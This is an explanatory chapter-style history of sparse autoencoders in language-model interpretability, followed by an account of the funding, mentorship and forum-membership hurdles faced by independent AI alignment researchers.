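The logit lens translates a model's internal activations into guesses about the next token, so it can't easily identify the concepts the model used to reach those guesses. An obvious alternative is to record which texts activate each neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

The likely cause is superposition. A model may need to represent more features of a text than it has neurons, so each feature is spread across several neurons and the features overlap. The overlap causes little interference when only a few features are active at once. Anthropic researchers studied the effect in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

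Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three features. French text sets the neurons to (1, 0), legal terms set them to (0, 1) and dollar signs set them to (0.6, 0.8), each multiplied by the strength of the feature. The first neuron is active for both French and dollar signs, so it has no single meaning. If the neurons are at (3, 4), the text could contain French at strength 3 and legal terms at strength 4, or a dollar sign at strength 5. If all three features are equally rare, the dollar sign is the more likely explanation, because it requires only one rare feature instead of two.

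A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns to find such explanations. It takes a list of activations *x* from the language model, rewrites it as a longer list *c* of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *c*. In the version that Hoagy Cunningham and his co-authors used in 2023, it works like this:

1. It compares the input with each feature in its dictionary, the table *M* of features it has learned so far, and adds an adjustment *b*. It replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU, so *c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*).
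2. It adds the active features back together in proportion to their strengths. The result is its copy of the input, *x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*.
3. It adjusts *M* and *b* to reduce the loss, which is ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁.

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the input and the copy. The second part is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by α, a number the researcher chooses. In the two-neuron example, both explanations rebuild (3, 4) exactly, so neither has any reconstruction error. If α is 0.1, the French and legal explanation has a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 and the dollar sign explanation has a loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so training favours the dollar sign.

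The penalty has to be about the right size. If α is zero, both explanations have the same loss. If α is above 10, the lowest loss comes from reporting no features, which gives a reconstruction error of 25 and no penalty.

With only two neurons, the three directions overlap so much that the first step would often mix them up. A real layer has hundreds of dimensions, so many features can be almost at right angles to each other, and a small negative *b* is enough to switch off those that match the input only slightly. The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so a person or another language model has to work out what each one means from the texts in which it is active.

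### From an interim report to a conference paper

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the method at Conjecture, the company where Janus also worked. In December 2022 they posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They described the results as preliminary and said they were publishing early so that others could start using the method.

They first tested it on artificial data that they had built from features of their own choosing, so they knew the right answer. For each true feature they found the most similar feature in the autoencoder's dictionary, then averaged the similarities:

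mean max cosine similarity = the average, over true features *g*, of the highest cos(*f*, *g*) for any learned feature *f*.

A score of 1 means the autoencoder has found the direction of every true feature. It recovered almost all of them, which slightly surprised the researchers. It did so across a nearly tenfold range of penalties, and with dictionaries up to eight times as large as the true number of features.

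Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers had to check their results indirectly. One check was to train two autoencoders separately and compare them. They reasoned that features can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so a feature that both autoencoders find is probably real. The results on a small language model looked so different from those on artificial data that they wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions. Their slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, cover further work from January and February 2023, in which a much smaller model gave results closer to those on artificial data.

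Conjecture's code was proprietary. In the months before that summer's SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, the forum post *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* announced a replication of the experiments on artificial data, with public code. It also reported replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai, and invited anyone interested in similar work to get in touch. Robert Huben wrote an explainer, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*. In one of its examples, a model predicts "prince" because its activations are a sum of a royal feature, a male feature and a young feature. Huben became a co-author of the conference paper.

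In July 2023 Logan Riggs posted *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. One feature he studied closely was active on the dollar signs that mark formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting system. It was spread over three to several hundred neurons, depending on how he counted. He worried that he was fooling himself by looking only at the examples that activated the feature most strongly, so he also checked weaker ones and wrote his own sentences. Adding the word "sold", which made the dollar sign look like money, sharply reduced the activation.

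Riggs then spent about two minutes on each of the 70 features that two dictionaries agreed on most, in case the first feature was an exception. He included a list of failures, such as the logit lens producing nothing meaningful for the dollar-sign feature. He thanked Neel Nanda, an established interpretability researcher, for pushing him to be more rigorous.

Cunningham, who attended SERI MATS that summer, replaced these personal judgments with a score. In *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* he used a procedure from OpenAI in which GPT-4 reads passages where a feature is active and describes the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

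The results were good for the neurons in one layer. But in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, the learned features scored no better than the ordinary coordinates. Cunningham put the graph of this result first in its section because it used OpenAI's main measure, then explained why he thought it was misleading. The coordinates tended to stay active through a whole passage, such as one full of numbers, so a description could score well by picking out the right passages even if it predicted nothing about the words within them. When he scored the most active passages and the randomly chosen ones separately, the learned features scored higher in both groups. His explanation is plausible, although he found it only after seeing an unwelcome result.

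In September 2023, nine months after the interim report, the group released Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Its authors were Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Riggs, Huben and Sharkey. They studied two open models from EleutherAI, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. These are the first five features in one of their dictionaries, in arbitrary order:

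| What the feature responds to, according to GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of personal names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The scores are modest. One description was worse than having none, and the feature with the highest score seems to have more than one meaning. But in the early layers, the learned features scored much better on average than single coordinates, random directions or the results of two older statistical methods. By layer 4 they did about as well as one of the older methods, independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage.

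A second experiment tested whether the model uses the features. It started with a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which Pythia should complete with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied feature strengths from the second run into the first, a few at a time. They needed fewer changes to get the second run's predictions with these features than with principal component analysis, the other older method. This is better evidence than the scores because it doesn't depend on anyone's description of a feature.

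They also reported what the autoencoders missed. When they replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's copy, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, meaning its uncertainty about the next token went from that of a choice among 25 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 40. A developer using these features to look for dangerous behaviour would miss anything in the part the copy lost. The method also worked poorly on neurons in the middle and later layers, where many of the learned features never became active.

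The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Infra-Bayesianism took almost five years to reach that stage.

### Volunteers, grants and shared code

Training such an autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics card. Few other experiments on language models needed so little computing power, so the subject suited people without a laboratory. The group still needed models to study, computing power for many runs and access to GPT-4 for the scoring. EleutherAI had built the models and provided computing power that the company CoreWeave had donated. OpenAI gave credits for the scoring.

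EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build a public copy of GPT-3. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). The group worked on a Discord chat server that anyone could join, and kept almost all its discussions public. A member with an idea would usually try it alone, recruit others if it looked promising, and then ask to use the group's computers. Newcomers could read old discussions to learn how a project had developed, including the failures that papers tend to leave out.

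Phang and colleagues reported that a few people with hardly any background in computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks. They called this evidence anecdotal, and as leading members of EleutherAI they had reason to be proud of it. They also admitted that volunteers often lost interest or delivered work late, and that outsiders could take ideas from the public discussions without giving credit. The sparse autoencoder group accepted these risks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the forum post announcing their paper, they named their EleutherAI channel and said which author to ask about each part. Another post, *Sparse Autoencoders Future Work*, suggested projects for others.

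Some of the authors also needed an income. The LTFF supported Riggs and Cunningham, and a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, supported Huben. Cunningham also credited SERI MATS with helping him greatly, and the LTFF had contributed $316,000 to that programme in June 2022, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) grant report. The fund had given Riggs $40,000 every six months for two years. One of these grants was for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers, not for interpretability. If the fund had held him strictly to that plan, or stopped supporting him after six months, he might not have been free to work on autoencoders.

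None of the five authors listed a university affiliation. They listed EleutherAI, SERI MATS (by then usually called MATS), the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, an alignment organisation that Sharkey had joined after leaving Conjecture. The paper is good evidence that people outside universities could do this research, but not that people without degrees could, because affiliations don't show what anyone studied. And Sharkey was already a professional researcher when he started the project.

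The posts gave funders and employers much better evidence of experimental skill than an essay could. Riggs's July post showed how he tested an idea he favoured, and Cunningham's showed how he handled a result he didn't want. Both posts belonged to a project with public code and named the people who had helped, so a funder could ask those people who had done what. Later researchers could get small grants for similar work. Manifund, a charitable funding website, lists $55,000 for four to six months of independent research on improving sparse autoencoders and $4,000 for training open-source ones.

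### Had academics already done it?

A commenter called Scott asked under the paper's announcement whether the group had looked for similar ideas in academic research. He listed seven papers on making neural networks sparse and pointed out that most of the introduction's citations were to other AI safety teams. One author replied that he had searched for earlier work, but only on breaking down the activations of an already trained model. He had little confidence in training models to be easy to interpret from the start, but he recognised almost none of the papers Scott listed and admitted that this suggested "a big hole in my knowledge".

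He promised to add more background, and a later version of the paper has a related-work section that cites three of Scott's seven papers. The forum thus provided part of a peer review, quickly and in public, but only because someone who knew the literature happened to read the announcement. Kosoy had a similar experience with an idea that economists had published first.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged that they were solving a well-known problem called sparse dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field had studied in the 1990s. Another team had applied the method to a language model in 2021. The independent researchers added a simple version that needed little compute, an automatic way to compare it with alternatives, and evidence that the features affected a model's output. This was a useful contribution, but smaller than someone who had read only the forum might have thought.

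The comparison with older methods was also less even than it looked. The same author explained in the comments that he had given independent component analysis 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders because his software for it was slow. He doubted that more data would have helped much, since the method can't find more features than a layer has dimensions, but he thought the method might then have beaten the baseline in the paper.

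Some academics remained unimpressed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical song on a Stanford University web page, mocks sparse autoencoders as a rebranding of older techniques. Its line "Preparadigmatic for me, but not for thee" is a fair criticism of how some forum writers described the field, because the study of sparse representations had plenty of settled methods even if alignment had none.

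### What happened when laboratories tried it

Anthropic was working on the same idea. Its researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and split those neurons' activity into as many as 131,072 features. They used 8 billion examples, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used for any one autoencoder. They also found interpretable features, and they cited the interim reports and the independent group's paper as separate investigations of the same approach.

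The two teams used different models and their results agreed, which makes it less likely that either result was a fluke. But the teams were not completely independent. Both started from Anthropic's work on superposition, and Bricken, who replicated Conjecture's experiment at Anthropic, had commented on a draft of Conjecture's report. Neither team had yet shown that the features would help make a model safer.

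Companies then scaled up the method. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic extracted 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and the start-up Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* calls sparse autoencoders the most successful tool of their kind so far, and its first two references for them are Conjecture's forum report and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Volunteers could still contribute at this scale. EleutherAI released free software for describing features automatically and estimated that it could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about $1,300, versus about $200,000 with earlier methods.

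The most damaging evidence came from Google DeepMind. Longterm Wiki reports that in March 2025 DeepMind found sparse autoencoders worse than simple linear probes on practical safety tasks, and made research on them a lower priority. To build a probe, a researcher collects labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and finds the one direction in the model's activations that best separates them. The probe is just

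score = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *w* is that direction and a score above zero means "harmful".

A probe has an advantage in such a test because it learns from the labels and from all of the model's activity. An autoencoder learns its features without being trained for a particular use, and it loses some information when reconstructing the activations. If the dictionary splits harmful requests among several features or misses some of them, a detector built from those features will miss some too. A probe is therefore probably the better choice when a developer already knows what to look for and has examples of it.

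But researchers can't train a probe for a problem they haven't thought of, and sparse autoencoders may still help them find such problems. In their work on personas, Marks and colleagues cited a feature for morally dubious characters in GPT-4o. The researchers who found that feature used a sparse autoencoder, so they did not have to guess in advance that it existed.

Other researchers have tried to define more precisely where the method works. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* lists SAEBench, a set of standard tests by Adam Karvonen, Joseph Bloom and 13 colleagues, and a paper whose title claims that sparse autoencoders are good for steering a model's behaviour "If You Select the Right Features". Standard tests like SAEBench would have made the first forum posts easier to judge, because the writers of each post chose their own measures.

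Cunningham and colleagues originally hoped that researchers could one day list all of a model's features in terms people can understand, and so guarantee that it would not deceive anyone. By 2026 no one had come close to such a list, and sparse autoencoders were one tool among several. Some of the newer alternatives first reached many alignment researchers through LessWrong, as sparse autoencoders had. A post from December 2025 described Activation Oracles, language models trained to explain another model's activations in words, and one from May 2026 introduced a method called exemplar partitioning. Both posts linked to nostalgebraist's post on the logit lens.

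## People who left or could not get in, and the advice against working alone

Muehlhauser, Soares, Wentworth, Byrnes and Kosoy all entered alignment through the forums and ended up with paid work in the field. Success stories like theirs are subject to survivorship bias, because people who succeed keep posting and write guides for newcomers, while people who give up mostly stop writing.

Suppose 20 researchers won grants, and all 20 had posted on LessWrong first. To work out their own chances, a newcomer would also need to know how many people posted serious work in the hope of a grant. The success rate would be 80% if 25 people did, but only 1% if 2,000 did.

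Two people for whom the route had not worked, or not yet, described their experience in detail.

### Four years of trying

In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn (2020) explained why he was giving up after four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. He had finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014 with very good grades, but had no graduate degree. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, and did not want to move for family reasons. He had no complaints about how people had treated him, and told readers not to follow him out of the field.

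He began in April 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University, where he experimented with interrupting AI systems that learn from rewards. He also spent much of that year looking for a job or internship. From 2017 he worked part-time and tried to impress particular employers. He started programming a planning algorithm, hoping that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on large-scale risks, would hire him. Ought, a research non-profit, turned him down, but he wrote improvements to one of its programs anyway. Then the alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. When the funding ended, the LTFF and the EA Foundation's fund both rejected his applications.

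His post opens with a diagram of what independent alignment research requires. He had trouble with every part of it:

| Requirement | What he had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Nine months from Christiano | Two funds rejected him, and he knew of no other promising source |
| Time | The months that the funding bought | He lost some of it to "dawdling", which he got under control only in early 2020 |
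| Study and knowledge | Good software and writing skills, and months of self-study | He knew less mathematics, machine learning and research method than most young alignment researchers |
| Results | Code and experiments | They were not clearly good enough for Christiano to keep paying |
| Relationships | Goodwill from almost everyone he met | He was not close enough to anyone who could persuade the fund managers of his potential |
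| Travel and location | A place at a research camp in Toronto | He lived far from other researchers and could not pay for the months of the camp |

These requirements depend on each other. Money buys time to study, study leads to results, and results help to win the next grant. Money also pays for travel, which lets someone in Kagoshima meet people who might recommend him. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, where small teams try out research projects, accepted rmoehn for 2020 and chose his proposal for one of the teams, but he couldn't find funding for March to May, when the camp took place.

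Someone with a nine-month grant has to learn the subject, produce something and get to know the right people before the money runs out, while an employee can have a bad nine months and still draw a salary. One recipient of such a grant was also studying the basics of machine learning for the third time.

His explanation for the failure changed over time. In March 2020 he thought his biggest strategic mistake was chasing results and jobs from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning. By December he thought projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, perhaps the theory of programming languages, which already interested him. The following May he added that he would have kept building relationships with researchers in that area. These explanations are sensible, but one person's history can't show which change would have been enough.

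Posting was also not enough to keep one researcher in alignment. Before he left, he had written up 23 possible research projects and organised an online writing group for alignment researchers. His most popular LessWrong article is about leaving the field.

### Trying to become legible after work

In May 2023 a software engineer explained in a post why they were not yet doing technical alignment research full time. They had a bachelor's degree in computer science with a minor in mathematics, a remote programming job and a little experience with machine learning. They had rent to pay, so they needed a grant or a research job. To get either, they had to show evidence of their ability, and the usual advice was to write on LessWrong until they had enough. The engineer gave several reasons why this had not worked.

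The most unusual reason was secrecy. The engineer was interested in Wentworth's work on abstraction and worried that a good idea about it might also help companies build more powerful AI. Anyone who keeps their best ideas private has nothing to show a funder. A commenter replied that people should mostly avoid research that would be harmful for others to know about. The engineer objected that interpretability might be both dangerous and essential. The commenter's source recommended publishing in such cases, because unpublished research quickly loses its value.

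The worry is reasonable in principle, but a newcomer can't easily judge whether an untested idea is dangerous, and most untested ideas are not good enough to be dangerous. Sending the idea privately to an established researcher would remove some of the risk, if the researcher replied.

The engineer also considered demonstrating skills instead of ideas. They thought public notes on technical reading would mostly show conscientiousness. Much the same was true of Soares's book reviews, but MIRI could also test him at a workshop. The engineer thought a programming project would take time better spent on original research. They believed their best qualities were learning quickly, curiosity and coming up with ideas, and knew of no test for them.

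The engineer also slept badly, was tired after a day of programming, and found it hard to write clearly enough to help anyone. They wanted to work with someone who knew more mathematics, but doubted that this wish would win them a grant. They had already spent what they called an embarrassingly long time trying to get rich enough to fund themselves. Byrnes had managed to write while holding a job and raising children, but he also had a doctorate to show a funder.

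In reply, a guest manager at the LTFF wrote that the fund was often keen to pay people 70% of what they could earn in industry to try alignment research for about six months. Another reader warned that funding had been tight since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. A third, who was married with two children, found grants of six to twelve months far too insecure.

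The engineer still hoped to be doing research full time within a year or two, and was about to join the online part of Wentworth's training at SERI MATS. This hope came partly from the example of a researcher who had moved very quickly from making independent video games to running a grant-funded alignment non-profit, though the engineer could not know how many other game developers had tried to do the same.

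Even these two accounts come from a favourable sample. Both writers had computer science degrees, wrote well and had some contact with established researchers. Someone who published two posts, got no replies and went back to their old job probably never wrote about it.

### What goes wrong when people work alone

A supervisor can tell a doctoral student at their next meeting that a research question is poor, but an independent researcher with the same question may finish and publish the whole project and then have to guess why nobody commented.

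In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grant report, Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the fund, described three pitfalls of independent research. He was explaining an $80,401 grant to Tegan McCaslin, whom the fund was supporting for the third time to do independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. He thought the largest danger was that research could become "detached from the actual concerns of a field" and so be worth almost nothing. He also worried that independent researchers get too little feedback on their projects and skills, and that even good work may go unread because its author has no organisation or network to share it.

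A researcher with few readers gets few objections, and so can easily spend months on a question that nobody else needs answered. The result then attracts even fewer readers. Eth thought that McCaslin had kept in touch with the field's concerns, but that her work had received less attention than it deserved. He suggested that she share more unfinished work, for instance on the EA Forum. Sharing a draft takes little effort and can expose a mistake early, but nobody is obliged to read it.

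Projects also tend to shrink. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Some advice on independent research*, guessed at the usual course of a grant. An enthusiastic newcomer gets funding for a plausible project and makes some early progress, then hits an obstacle that turns out to be more serious than it looked. They cut the project down, find it still too ambitious and move to a small part of the original question. By then the grant is nearly over, so they publish something unfinished. Readers praise the effort, but the researcher is disappointed and goes on to something else.

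Marius Hobbhahn was then a doctoral student who had done independent alignment research on the side for about a year. His story is an informed guess based on conversations with many people who were considering it too, but he didn't count how many grants went this way. He worried that a bad experience could put people off the field for good, including people who would have done well in a research group.

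One reader recognised the problem, having started out expecting to produce something original without the background to know which ideas were new or which parts were hard. He learned a lot, but the attempt discouraged him from doing more for a long time. Rmoehn complained that he could tell whether software he wrote worked, but research always left him doubting whether it was any use.

An independent researcher wrote a long comment under career advice by Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher. The commenter had left a job, studied for six months and then begun experimental research alone. They advised against going for long without knowing whether something works, which they distinguished from knowing whether it is valuable. A small experiment on a language model can fail within an hour, and the researcher can fix it and run it again. That may be why people working alone often choose interpretability,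 as the commenter predicted. But fast experiments don't protect against the largest danger Eth described, because a person can still spend a year getting quick, clear answers to the wrong question.

The same commenter made up for the lack of colleagues by inventing four: an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no loyalty to the project. The commenter wrote minutes of meetings between these characters and sometimes had GPT-4 play them. This sounds useful for remembering objections, but it can't supply knowledge that neither the researcher nor the language model has, such as what another team recently tried but never published.

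### When working alone makes sense

Hobbhahn pointed out an apparent paradox in independent research. Independent researchers have to choose a good question, plan the work, keep going without a boss and notice their own mistakes. Organisations would often want to hire anyone who can do all this. People who can't do it yet need a mentor, and working alone doesn't provide one.

He thought there were good exceptions. A doctoral student with research training can try alignment as a side project. Someone with an unusual research agenda may find that no organisation is pursuing it, as Wentworth did. Others want part-time work or, like Byrnes, don't want to move. There may also be too few jobs, in which case independent work can be a way to prepare for one.

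Before any of this, Hobbhahn wanted people to decide whether they were trying to discover something or to learn. People who asked him about independent research often realised in conversation that they really wanted to understand and repeat existing work. He suggested that they follow a published course of study, alone or with others. Rmoehn reached much the same conclusion after spending years on projects he lacked the background for.

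Hobbhahn recommended that people who do start a project write a plan of two or three pages covering the goal, the steps, related research and how success would help. He advised them to send it to more senior people early, but not so early that the feedback is something they could have worked out for themselves. He also suggested looking for collaborators and applying to programmes such as SERI MATS, even with a low chance of getting in. He wrote that independent researchers have to make their own certificate, whereas a university eventually gives its students one. He told them to commit to publishing an answer, even if it was "I tried the following things and nothing worked".

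This is good advice, but most of it involves researchers arranging for themselves some of what an organisation would provide, so it is easiest to follow for people who already know someone to write to. Hobbhahn acknowledged that contacting strangers and sharing half-formed ideas can be frightening for people who don't feel established in the community. He himself had kept a place in a doctoral programme to return to after six months of full-time research.

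### Should funders pay for long independent careers?

In December 2020 a reader asked the LTFF's managers what happened to independent researchers when their grants ran out, fearing that many would retreat to universities or established organisations because the fund rarely renewed its support. Adam Gleave, one of the managers, answered that the fund was happy to renew grants for people who had made strong progress. But he thought it was hard to do great work alone, and he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit a researcher before supporting them for long. He said some of his colleagues were more willing to support independent researchers long-term because they worried about bad incentives in established organisations, especially universities.

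Another participant objected that there were not enough jobs, and that entry-level positions in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence of whether the applicant would have done well. Asya Bergal, another manager, agreed, and gave this as one of her reasons for funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed too, and said he often saw extremely talented people fail to get into doctoral programmes. He was glad to support people between a rejection and a job, since employers avoid risky hires and a grant gives people time to build a portfolio. He remained hesitant about a large share of the field working alone for years, because organisations provide structure and mentorship. If organisations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow.

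The objector replied that the founders of the existing organisations had managed without alignment mentors, and that new researchers had more support than those founders did. The founders' success shows that managing without mentors is possible, but relying on their example is survivorship bias again, because would-be founders who failed left no organisations to serve as examples.

Gleave's decisions a few months later show what he meant by a compelling case. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, he wrote that he applied "a fairly high bar" to long-term independent research, then explained why Adam Shimi had cleared it. Shimi, who organised the Alignment Forum reviews, received $60,000 for a year. He had a doctorate in computer science, Evan Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week, and he wanted to join an organisation but had struggled to find a position during the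 pandemic. Rmoehn, who had applied to the fund the year before, had only a bachelor's degree and no such mentor.

In the same report, Gleave argued that doctoral students were worth supporting because a doctorate usually teaches research well and is a valuable credential. The fund gave one student $250,000, enough for four grants the size of Shimi's.

A critic later accused the fund of being sceptical about independent research while sending people to graduate school, which the critic said lasts five to ten times as long and can waste just as much talent. The critic also linked to research on graduate students' mental health. One of the fund's managers denied the charge, saying the fund had paid for many more people to do independent research than to attend graduate school. The manager was even more hesitant to recommend a doctorate than independent research, but wrote that independent research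 is "a pretty big trap" for certain people.

They also disagreed about the arithmetic. The manager pointed out that the risk does not grow in proportion to the length of a doctorate, because many students quit when it doesn't suit them. Suppose ten people begin five-year doctorates that are wrong for them. If five leave after one year and five finish, they spend an average of three years each, which is three times as long as a one-year grant, not five times. The five who finish also have a degree that employers outside alignment recognise, whereas someone who has spent a year on an unsuccessful grant may have only a gap on their CV.

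Graduate school doesn't prevent drift either. Gleave supported a grant to an Oxford doctoral student whose work so far had little direct bearing on the long-term future. He estimated about a 25% chance that the student would not move to more relevant work within three years, because early research topics tend to stick. The objector of December 2020 also pointed out that a doctoral student working on alignment in an ordinary department is partly an independent researcher anyway. A supervisor who knows nothing about alignment can teach research method but may not notice when the student's question no longer matters.

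The better choice therefore depends on whether a person has research training. For someone who has never done research, a doctorate under a supervisor who understands alignment is probably better, if they can get a place and live on the stipend. Someone who already has the training can try alignment research far more cheaply on a short grant. The critic suggested reminding grant recipients that they could stop at any time and return the remaining money, which would make the trial cheaper still. The manager thought the fund had already done this a few times.

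Organisations have not grown fast enough to resolve this. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. They said organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they looked for recruits who needed little supervision. A strong reference from a trusted colleague who had worked with the applicant counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Teichman drew on impressions rather than measurements, and MATS has an interest in the finding because its programme provides such references. But if he is right, people who work alone cannot get the kind of reference employers value most, however good their posts are.

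### An unknown failure rate

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed independent alignment researchers from their first grant or first serious post to see how many stayed in the field, so their failure rate is unknown. Wentworth's guess about people who could answer Hamming's questions does not provide that rate, because it leaves out everyone whose answers were unclear.

The available numbers mostly describe people who got in somewhere. MATS (2026) reported on a survey of 123 former participants, many of whom had publications and jobs in AI safety. MATS warns that successful people were more likely to respond and treats the results as an upper bound. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Most of these benefits are hard to get alone. By summer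 2026 the programme had about 2,200 applicants for some 120 places, an admission rate of about 5%. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the growth in applications at roughly twentyfold over three years. The survey did not cover what happened to the people MATS rejected.

Other counts have similar gaps. In a survey of alignment researchers, about 80% had funding and about 75% had been doing the work for more than a year. The organisers reasonably took this as a sign that they had reached active researchers, but such a survey can't reach people who have stopped. A smaller survey in Australia and New Zealand did include outsiders, with 20 of its 37 respondents still hoping for a role in AI safety. Respondents rated the lack of local, well-paid jobs and the lack of mentorship as moderate barriers, at 3.11 and 3.03 on a scale from 0 to 5. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026)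 describes an attempt to map the whole field for MATS by finding every organisation and estimating its staff and spending, which leaves out people working alone at home.

A funder is better placed to find out, because it has a list of everyone it paid. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) investigated what had become of the fund's early grantees, using public information and consulting few other people. He kept one version of his evaluation private, partly because researchers who had produced nothing might feel worse after a negative public review. He also thought most of them had probably taken reasonable risks. His concern was justified, but a funder could still ask everyone who received or was refused a grant what they were doing two years later, and publish the totals without names.

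## Who may post: Alignment Forum membership and the rules on AI-written text

A LessWrong moderator has to approve a newcomer's post before a funder can read it. Anyone can open an account and submit a post, but the moderators have become much stricter since 2023, first because of a rush of new users and then because of text written by language models. The Alignment Forum was selective from the start. In 2021 an applicant complained that it was closed to the public, and the forum made submission easier within months.

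### From a first post to the Alignment Forum

When someone starts a first post, LessWrong shows them a notice comparing it to a university application. Moderators read the post before it appears, looking for a clear introduction and answers to well-known counterarguments, and they hold posts about AI to a particularly high standard. If they reject it, LessWrong gives the author some feedback and displays the post, without the username, on a public page where anyone can check the decision. Accepted authors can at first publish one post a week and three comments a day, and these limits loosen as they gain karma. Moderators also watch their next few submissions.

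A post about alignment can reach the Alignment Forum if a member or administrator promotes it. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, outsiders have also been able to submit work directly since August 2021. They get a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if the answer is no. Meanwhile the post appears on LessWrong, and the administrators take the reaction there into account. The administrators will probably accept the post if several Alignment Forum members are discussing it.

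Full members can post and comment without review and can promote other people's work. In 2021 there were about 50 to 100 of them, and the AI Alignment Forum warned that the group would "not grow quickly". To become a member, a candidate needed several existing members to be excited about their work, and working on alignment professionally was not enough. The best way to join was to write a lot on LessWrong and have much of it promoted.

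That year, one member said they had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post. A moderator replied that a few members did almost all the promoting. A newcomer's chance of promotion therefore depends partly on whether one of a few busy people reads the post. The administrators accept missing some good work because they want researchers to be able to trust that everything on the site is worth reading.

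### The applicant who heard nothing

In 2020 a doctoral student working on interpretability applied twice to join the Alignment Forum and got no reply. He was writing a long review of interpretability research with a co-author who was already a member. He applied a third time, again got no reply, and the co-author asked a moderator about it. The student didn't learn until the week before they published the review, in April 2021, that people usually became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators invited them.

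The co-author posted the review on the Alignment Forum. The student's name was on it, but he could not reply there to comments on his own work. When he asked again about joining, a moderator told him he would not be promoted and that nobody was responsible for promotions. He then complained publicly that the forum had been closed for more than six months, and asked the moderators to publish their standards.

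A moderator apologised, but disagreed that the forum was closed. He said members were more like a conference committee than authors, because any of them could put other people's work in front of the whole field. Most people with posts on the forum were not members. The application form only collected information for the next round of invitations, and it carried a warning that the forum accepted very few people. Almost every researcher the team consulted while planning the site had refused to take part in a completely open forum. The student could not answer comments because of a software bug, which the moderator promised to fix.

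The student was right that the process misled people, since anyone who submits a form expects an answer. Even regular users had not realised that moderators routinely promoted comments from LessWrong, and one of them had never noticed the FAQ. The standards were also unclear. Another moderator told a new member that he had been let in because of his good comments on LessWrong, his attendance at certain events and being "someone whose name I recognize". Those are reasonable grounds for trusting someone, but they favour people who already know the moderators. The student worried that the forum would look like an old boys' club.

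They also disagreed about whether the forum was harder to get into than academic publishing. The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get his review onto the forum. The moderator thought that for someone outside academia, getting into a conference was much harder than writing a LessWrong post and asking an administrator to look at it. Both were probably right, but about different kinds of outsider. A doctoral student has a supervisor who can explain how to write a conference paper, while a self-taught programmer may already have been reading LessWrong for years.

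The moderator told the student that the team had considered him and decided he did not yet meet the bar. But the moderator admitted that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability, because researchers could publish it in ordinary computer science venues and much of it happened out of the moderators' view. This was a serious weakness in a group that chose which work the field would see. Two years later, independent researchers were producing some of their most checkable work in interpretability.

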